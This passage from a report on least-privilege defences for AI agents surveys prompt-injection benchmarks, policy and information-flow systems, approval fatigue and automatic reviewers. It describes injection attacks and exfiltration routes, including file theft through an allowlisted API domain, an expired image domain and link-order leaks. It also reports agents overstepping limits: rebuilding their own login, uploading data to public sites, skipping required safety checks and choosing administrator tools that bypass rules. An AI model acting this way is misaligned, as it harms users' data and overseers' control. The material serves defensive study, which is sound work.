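Labels also have to be preserved during long tasks. When an agent's conversation grows too long, the harness usually replaces older parts with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if the summary drops the labels, later checks will fail. If the summary instead takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or keeping untrusted text in variables as FIDES does.

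### SEAgent: rules for paths between tools

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual pieces of data. It uses mandatory access control, meaning that a central policy sets what is allowed and agents cannot change it. Each tool's label records whether the tool acts on local files, outside services or physical devices, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. The label also records whether the tool's output is personal and whether anyone has checked that output for malicious content.

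As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others. Its rules forbid certain paths through this graph. The main rule against prompt injection blocks a call that would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity if information has flowed to that call from an outside tool with unchecked output.

This approach works well when several agents cooperate. In one demonstration, a user installed a search agent that contained hidden instructions to ask the smart lock agent to open the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but without SEAgent, the lock agent obeyed. SEAgent blocks the call regardless of what the agents said to each other, because the graph shows a path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool.

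SEAgent's main rule is too coarse for the invoice task. If the invoices arrive through an outside service, the proper email and the injected one follow the same path from the invoice reader to the email tool, so SEAgent would block both. If the invoices are in a local folder, the rule does not apply, even if strangers wrote them, because it covers only outside tools. SEAgent's rules can test arguments, so an administrator could add an exception for emails to accounts, like the Progent rule above.

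SEAgent also allows any call that no rule forbids. Its rules therefore form a denylist, unlike Progent's allowlist, so a missing rule is easy to overlook.

### What AgentDojo measures

All three research teams with published figures here tested their systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces created to measure prompt injection. The agent gets realistic tasks in office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. One banking task asks it to pay a bill stored in a text file. The attacker controls some of the text the agent reads and has a separate goal, such as sending as much money as possible to another account.

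The first version had 97 user tasks. Pairing each with the attacker goals for its area gave 629 security tests, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 in the version it used. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

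The main measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of security tests in which the attacker achieves their goal, and the task completion rate, which the benchmark records both with and without attacks. A defence must do well on both, because an agent could reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing every task.

### Results on AgentDojo

| System | Attack success, without and with the defence | Task completion when nobody attacks |
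|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% and 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| FIDES | 152 successful attacks and 0 | 84% without, 50% with |
| SEAgent | 39.1% and 0% | Measured on another benchmark |

The Progent and FIDES results are for agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The completion figures for FIDES are equally weighted averages of the four areas. Under attack, completion was 72% for the unprotected agent and 50% with FIDES, so the defence reduced completion by less than it did without attacks.

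The drop for FIDES was largest in banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on untrusted text. In banking, the agent often has to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is designed to block most actions that come from such instructions, so these tasks fail. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it did not need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still could not complete tasks that the policy forbids.

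FIDES also had information about the attacks in this test that it would lack in practice. AgentDojo does not label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing which ones attackers will use.

SEAgent's perfect score is hard to interpret without completion rates for the same tasks. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on API-Bank, which tests whether agents call tools correctly. SEAgent did about as well there as an unprotected agent and wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. But when Costa and colleagues tried policy checks on an ordinary agent without FIDES's variables, reading untrusted text ruled out many later actions, and completion on AgentDojo fell from 84% to 42%.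 SEAgent's main rule is similar, so it may well block many legitimate AgentDojo tasks.

Only Progent's results include a test against attacks designed to defeat it. Shi and colleagues tried three, including an automated search for effective injections and text telling the policy-writing model to permit every tool. These raised the attack success rate only slightly. FIDES was tested against a standard attack from the benchmark, and SEAgent against the benchmark's own cases. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against a new one.

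This matters less for FIDES than it would for a classifier, because FIDES's checks do not depend on how an attack is worded. Rewording an injection would not make an untrusted instruction trusted, so an adaptive attacker would instead look for mislabeled data or for harm that the policy allows. Adaptive attacks matter more for Progent, because a model that reads untrusted text drafts the changes to Progent's policy.

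AgentDojo is also becoming an easy test. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. The newer benchmark AgentDyn, described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, which are a harder test for defences that ignore everything an outsider asks for.

### Who writes the policy?

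Even a policy as short as the one for the invoice task is impractical to write by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model draft it from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. On AgentDojo, this first draft accounted for most of the protection. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the policy was never updated, compared with 39.9% without Progent.

The 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues had Progent accept every policy change automatically, including expansions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the low rate depended on the policy-writing model drafting sensible rules even after reading malicious text. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, which suggests that reviewing them is feasible, though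 a later section considers the drawbacks of such approvals.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees hold only if the policy is correct, and a tool result containing an attack may lead the model to loosen that policy. If the model wrongly decides that the invoice task needs access to the whole disk, Progent will enforce that policy and let the agent read the password file. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules written by hand with that knowledge stopped every attack.

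The request itself may also be malicious. In the Anthropic exercise described in the first section, an employee pasted in a prompt with instructions for Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. A model that drafted a policy from that prompt could reasonably permit both reading the credentials and sending them. Surapani and colleagues also warn that when a system derives permissions from a natural-language task, a manipulated prompt can contain requests beyond what the user intended.

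Giving the model a smaller job is one way to rely on it less. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems in which a model only extracts facts from the request, such as the recipient, and fixed rules make the decision. The model can still extract the wrong recipient, but it cannot create a new kind of permission.

### SkillScope: testing whether an action is needed

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs an action by removing that action. It examines agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent new abilities. One real skill, "deep-work", keeps a record of the user's work sessions. If the user asks for a chart of the past week, the skill also has the agent send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the user's computer and recent commands.

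SkillScope first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, and selects those that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates typical user requests and checks each selected action against them. An action is over-privileged if the request does not authorise it, or if the user still gets what they asked for when SkillScope removes the action and runs the task again. This is a practical test of whether an action belongs to N, the first section's term for the set of permissions the task needs. The chart still appears when SkillScope removes the Telegram message, so the message lies outside N.

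Wu and colleagues applied SkillScope to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of them (9.6%). The true share may be lower because SkillScope sometimes flags harmless skills. In a test on 100 over-privileged skills and 100 harmless ones, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. This means it caught 95 of the over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the harmless ones. If it also flagged 6% of the harmless skills in the marketplaces, about 3,900 of the 6,590 would be false alarms and the true share would be closer to 4%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six false alarms.

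SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the agent takes a suspicious action only when the request calls for it. In tests, this reduced over-privileged actions by 88.56%, leaving about one in nine, and every legitimate task still worked. SkillScope is therefore useful for catching a careless policy, but it can miss behaviour that appears only under a request it did not generate.

### PACE: permissions from the user's request alone

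*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that inspecting a skill in advance may not be enough. Suppose a skill's code sends an email, and its written instructions specify what the model should put in it. One version of the instructions calls for a fixed template, while another calls for a password to be included. The code is identical, so a check of the code alone can only allow both versions or restrict both. A reviewer can't safely rely on the skill's description either, because the attacker may have written that too.

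PACE checks each call just before it runs. It turns the user's authenticated request into a set of permissions with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time. This step uses only the request, so a web page, a tool's description or the agent's own output cannot add a permission, even if it affects the model's judgment of what is necessary. PACE then works out the effects of the proposed call, such as which resource it would change and whether the change would last, and compares them with those permissions. A second check traces whether secrets or untrusted data could reach an unsafe action, and looks for a way to break that path.

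This prevents a tool result from loosening the policy, as could happen with Progent, but it probably makes the agent less flexible. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email from Alice, the request alone isn't enough to determine which tools the agent will need. Progent can expand its policy after reading the list.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three model families. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14 more, and task completion fell by at most three percentage points. An automated search that adapted to the defence failed on all 30 of its targets, but with so few targets the true success rate could be as high as 10%.

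The formal guarantee and the test results belong to different versions of PACE. In the version with the full guarantee, a call stays blocked if the second check finds an unsafe path. The tested version could restore such a call if the user's request authorised its effects, and could repair a call without rechecking it. The good scores are evidence that the approach is practical, but they do not measure how many tasks the stricter version would complete.

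PACE also depends on the request being trustworthy, so a malicious prompt that an employee pastes in may count as permission. Millstone and colleagues address this with two policies written by different parties. The data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and the policy for a particular agent can only reduce it. Progent similarly lets an organisation add permanent rules that no task policy can override. A rule forbidding all agents to read the credentials file would have stopped the theft in Anthropic's exercise, whatever the employee pasted, provided it also covered shell commands that could open the file.

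## What does restriction cost, and who sets the limits?

Every limit on an agent either blocks some useful work or takes up somebody's time. As described earlier, FIDES cut task completion from 84% to 50%, and PyTorch's default loader would refuse something in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that researchers analysed. Designers can recover some of the lost work by letting a person approve exceptions, but safety then depends on that person's attention.

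### Do people read approval prompts?

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of it too. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and someone who never looked would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers have to show people a dangerous request and count how many refuse it.

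Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command during a coding session. Partway through the session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

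The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic reviewer the default. But even developers who caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still miss nearly half of them.

Surveys also suggest that developers don't always review agents' actions closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). It was higher among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This second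 gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many requests they approved. Warning developers about the risks may therefore not be enough to make them review actions closely.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read approval requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. It warns tool designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only show that the user is tired. Many tools do treat them that way by offering a "don't ask again" button. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked that button for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

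Even an attentive user may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

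One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the boundary need no approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulated approval under assumed levels of fatigue, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. A sandbox meets this condition fairly well, since it prompts for actions that cross the boundary. But it gives no warning of harm inside the boundary, such as the loss of a day's unsaved work in the project folder.

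### Letting a model approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. A model checks almost everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders anything it flagged by reasoning through the case.

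In Claude Code, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This stops the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps out instructions hidden in documents. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

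| Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. Anthropic accepted this added risk in exchange for fewer interruptions.

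The 83% catch rate in the first section comes from the 17% miss rate, which is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If an agent attempted ten such actions and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one got through would be about 84%. Automatic review therefore makes accidents rarer but doesn't limit the damage each one can do, so it works best inside a sandbox.

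In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, but the reviewer may take the request as permission. A better list of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the reviewer's mistake is about what the user meant.

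Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the result agrees with the experiment on paid testers. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

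A reviewer that reads only the text of a command can also miss what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on each project's Makefile. The paper's system, Caper, runs the command in a container, records what it does and gives a summary to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

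In a test with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary project tools, Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, including auto mode running on other companies' models. It blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. The researchers built this test themselves, but Caper also did best on an outside benchmark, allowing harm in 6.7% of tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, such as an email or a payment, so it runs commands with the network off.

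### Do agents choose the weakest tool that works?

Spare permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that works. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of them could complete it. The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would succeed. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

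Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one case, an agent had to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool was briefly unavailable and returned a message to retry, but the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

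Errors like this one made models choose over-privileged tools more often. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only five tasks, but it switched to a broad tool in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Models that are usually cautious may therefore be least cautious during an outage, when a mistake with an administrator's tool can do the most damage.

General safety training didn't fix over-privileged tool choices. One method cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate benchmark, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing a tool with limited privileges for a harmless one. Instructions to prefer narrow tools and retry before escalating helped, but less after failures.

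Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on examples of agents that kept to narrow tools, then rewarded them for doing the same in simulated tasks. Over-privileged choices fell to 39.7%, 27.0% and 18.9%, and the models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on general tests. Even the lowest rate is nearly one task in five, and withholding the broad tools would prevent those choices altogether. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since real tools don't fail on every first call, and newer models may do better.

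### Showing the agent fewer tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding risky tools until the agent needs them. The Tool Filter from the previous section chooses tools once, at the start of a task, but their system chooses again at every step. Each tool must have a description of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. A risky tool appears only if it is on the best route to the goal and a trusted step has supplied the authorisation. For example, an agent asked to reply to an email can't see the sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

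To find the best route, the system adds up a cost for each one:

cost = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to a route's total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The system picks the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus the total risk multiplied by λ, the weight the operator gives to risk. Suppose the agent could reach its goal in one step with a high-risk tool or in three steps with low-risk ones. With λ at 0.25, the short route scores 2 and the long one scores 3, so the system picks the short route. With λ at 2, the short route scores 9 and the long one still scores 3, so the system picks the long route.

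The main test used a scripted agent that obeyed every malicious instruction it could, with a library of about 100 tools.

| Tools shown | Risky tools visible per step | Tasks completed | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Those on the shortest route | 0.20 | 100% | 25% |
| Iyer and Babu's system, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 89% | 0% |
| Iyer and Babu's system, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 100% | 0% |

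A low λ caused failures because the system chose a risky shortcut and then withheld the tool for lack of authorisation. This blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorised action. A badly chosen setting can make the agent less useful without making it safer.

With seven real models, the system again stopped every targeted call and completed every task that needed authorisation. Its extra confirmation steps meant it used about 17% more tokens than a setup that showed only the tools on the shortest route. But if an attacker could forge the authorisation, the injection rate in the scripted test went back up to 25%.

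The perfect scores come from a benchmark that Iyer and Babu wrote, where every tool has a correct description and every goal is a precise state such as "email sent". People rarely make requests that precisely, and someone would have to describe and rate each tool. The result shows that hiding tools need not reduce task success when the descriptions are right, but it gives little idea of how often the descriptions would be right in an ordinary office.

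### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in companies' cloud systems and can fix them. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Two of its engineers, Mehta and Agarwal, describe a year of running it in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). Four incidents changed the design, and none involved an attacker:

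- When its GitHub token expired, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use.
- It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free public website that extracts text.
- It found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
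- It had instructions to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. Logging failed after the third, but the agent remembered a similar case that had ended well and shut the machine down anyway.

The engineers compare three ways to give such an agent access.

| Approach | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standing credentials | The agent can work unattended | Any code in the sandbox can steal or misuse them |
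| Human review | A person can stop a mistake | A person has to be available for every change |
| Permission for a single call | The agent can work unattended with no lasting credential to steal | A permitted action can still be a mistake |

Microsoft now combines the second and third. As with Claude Code's masked credentials, programs in the sandbox hold only a placeholder, and a proxy outside adds the real credential to outgoing requests. But Microsoft's placeholder works only once, for one tool call, destination and operation, so a malicious script can't reuse it while running.

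Single-use permissions would have prevented the first incident but not the fourth, where the agent had a valid permission and used it badly. For that reason, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires human approval for changes and blocks deletions. The engineers call this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. They are building a separate reviewer that would score each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Microsoft's documentation also describes an autonomous mode for situations the customer trusts the agent to handle.

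When the agent lacks a permission, an administrator can let it use theirs for a particular action. According to Microsoft's instructions for the product, ordinary users can't do this, and the action still fails if the administrator lacks the permission too. The result includes the name of the person who authorised the action.

Enforcement outside the agent has also had gaps. Microsoft found that an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another route that skipped the check. An outside tool server could also quietly expand what its tools did after Microsoft approved it.

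### What isolation hides from security teams

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs and files on their computers for signs of an attack. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, this software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing, because it could detect only the hypervisor process and nothing inside it. The isolation that protected the user's computer from the agent also prevented companies' security teams from monitoring the agent with this software.

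Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs. These can help a team work out what happened, but they arrive too late to stop a theft in progress. And if an injected instruction makes an agent send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Logs are also useless if nobody collects or reads them. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. A company that moves its agents into virtual machines should therefore set up monitoring at the same time, for example by recording each tool call in the harness and each connection at the proxy. Neither record shows everything that happens inside the machine.

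### Who should decide?

One option is to let users write their own rules in advance, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, a second left the decisions to a model, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

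The group with rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. The rules themselves did little harm, because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the minutes spent setting them.

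Yan's figures imply that people who had to approve each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that technical skill matters less than how many prompts people see and how easy those prompts are to judge. Yan's participants saw only 18 everyday actions, more than a third of them excessive.

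Anthropic recommends matching the isolation to the user's ability to supervise, which is why Cowork got a stricter boundary than Claude Code. Where users can't judge an exception, it thinks an administrator should set limits that no prompt can override. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed can work while one person watches one agent, but it becomes harder with several agents at once.

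It makes sense to give expert users more choices, but not to rely on their vigilance. Users know best what they want, so they should choose the task, the folder and the recipient. Administrators are better placed to decide what no agent may do, such as reading stored credentials or deleting customer records, because they can make the decision once, without a deadline. The product's developers have to enforce both kinds of limit and write approval prompts that explain a command's effects as well as showing the command.

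When people share an agent, Microsoft also sets its tools, memory and credentials based on the role of the person making the request, and never lets the agent exceed that person's authority. Otherwise, a junior employee could use the agent as a confused deputy, or add something to its memory that later influences an administrator's session.

A developer working alone has no administrator, so the product's default settings matter most. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A downloaded project can't turn on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks, so that choice stays with the user.

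## How can an agent do harm without exceeding its permissions?

An agent that has only the permissions its task needs can still do whatever harm those permissions allow, even if the administrator, the user and the product's developers all set their limits well and the software enforces them without a bug. An approved address may give the agent access to more than whoever approved it realised. A user may pass on an attacker's instructions. A program outside the sandbox may trust a file that the agent wrote. Permissions that are harmless separately may also be harmful together.

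### What an approved address allows

Claude Cowork could send data only to a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's launch, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through the API's domain.

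As Anthropic describes the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies the account making a request. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy found the destination on the allowlist and forwarded the traffic, so the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

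Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain grants every function available there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could contact. Cowork needed the API to run the model, but the same domain also stored files for any customer with a key. The allowlist therefore permitted uploads to a stranger's account, which no user's task required.

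Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine (VM) to inspect requests to the API. The proxy forwards only requests carrying the token that Cowork issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen inside the VM because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer. However, code with full control of the VM might be able to tamper with the proxy.

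This fix was fairly easy for Anthropic because it runs both the agent and the service. A company that approves a code-hosting site or cloud storage service has the same problem, because anyone can open an account there. But the company can't always limit requests to its own account.

An approved domain can also get a new owner. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma found a way to extract customer records from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Salesforce allowed its pages to load images only from approved domains. According to the researchers' report (reposted by Nytro, 2025, as *ForcedLeak*), one of those domains had expired, and they bought it for $5. They then put hidden instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, its reply included an image from the expired domain, and the request for that image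 sent customers' email addresses to the researchers' server.

Salesforce has since recovered the domain and now blocks its agents from sending output to addresses outside a list of trusted ones, according to The Hacker News (2025). This allowlist is better, but someone still has to maintain it. Least privilege includes limiting how long a permission lasts, and the old allowlist still included the domain after Salesforce no longer owned it. Regular checks of who owns each listed domain would have caught the problem.

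### When the user passes on the attack

In the Anthropic exercise from the first section, a prompt that an employee had pasted from an email led Claude to steal cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result measures how reliably Claude carried out those instructions, not how many employees would fall for the email.

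Either a file limit on the credentials folder or an egress control on the outgoing request would have stopped the theft, provided the employee could not waive it. When Claude Code's sandbox prompts for approval of a new host, an employee who trusts the email may well approve it. An administrator's rule would still apply, even if the email fooled the employee. The file limit is stronger, since an attacker who can't reach an outside server might use an approved one, as in the Cowork case. But it protects only the files that someone thought to list.

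After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat and might follow the prompt too. The researchers added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Programs that trust what the agent wrote

Suppose the invoice assistant saves its total in a file, and a payment program reads that file every night and pays the amount. The assistant has no permission to make payments, but anyone who controls the assistant can control the amount. This makes the payment program a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

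Coding agents work alongside many trusted programs outside their sandboxes, such as the developer's code editor. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report escaping the sandboxes of four coding tools. In almost every case, they had the agent write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe.

An agent can therefore cause harm through whatever other programs do with its files. Cohen and colleagues recommend running those programs under the agent's limits where possible, and requiring approval when an agent changes a file that can start a program automatically. In the invoice example, the payment program could treat the file as a request and check it before paying.

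### The lethal trifecta

The best-known dangerous combination of permissions is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving all three to one agent. An attacker can use the untrusted content to tell such an agent to find the private data and send it out.

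The theft needs all three. The table below applies this to some common sets of tools.

| What the agent can use | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A folder of the user's own notes | Yes | No | No |
| A web browser with no logins | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both of these | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A whole email account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The invoice assistant, limited to N | Yes | Yes | No, only the accounts department |

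A reviewer could reasonably approve the notes folder and the browser separately, because the danger appears only when one agent has both. Willison warns that MCP, the standard way to connect agents to extra tools, encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, so no single supplier can prevent the combination. Sometimes one product provides all three capabilities. GitHub's own MCP server could read issues that strangers had posted, open private projects and publish proposed code changes.

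Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. OpenAI says a prompt injection can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or the accuracy of its answers. Its security chief recommends the setting only for people at higher risk, because it disables some features.

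Removing every outbound route is difficult because many ordinary actions send data. Willison has collected several examples:

- Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted its browser to an allowlist, but the default list included a site where anyone can create an address and read whatever arrives there.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, it could load an outside image and leak data in the request.
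- Claude's web tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with links for individual letters, and the order in which Claude opened them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

Anthropic closed the last of these routes by stopping the tool from following such links. Even an agent that can only read web pages sends information through its choice of page. One choice among 26 links can convey up to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, enough to identify one letter of the alphabet.

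Another response is to keep all three permissions and rely on the model to resist malicious instructions. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. The attempts covered 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 3/n rule from the section on loaders gives an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate for similar scenarios. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He gives an example that auto mode might not catch, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a malicious package before running the tests.

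Willison also suggests making the private data less valuable. A coding agent can use credentials for a test account with a strict spending limit, so a thief gains little from them.

### Permissions that combine across actions and agents

The trifecta describes theft by an outsider, but permitted actions can also combine to reveal a secret without an attacker. Suppose a personnel agent may report the total pay of any group of ten or more people, but never one person's pay. If it reports the total for a team of eleven and for the same team without Maria, the difference is Maria's salary. Surapani and colleagues compare this to a long-known weakness in databases, but warn that the usual database defences, such as auditing queries and adding random noise, do not transfer directly to agents that combine results from many tools.

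*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the user's other appointments are ordinary meetings, and Thursday when one of them is a confidential job interview. The user is free on both days either way, so each offer is allowed. But someone who knows the pattern can infer the interview from an offer of Thursday.

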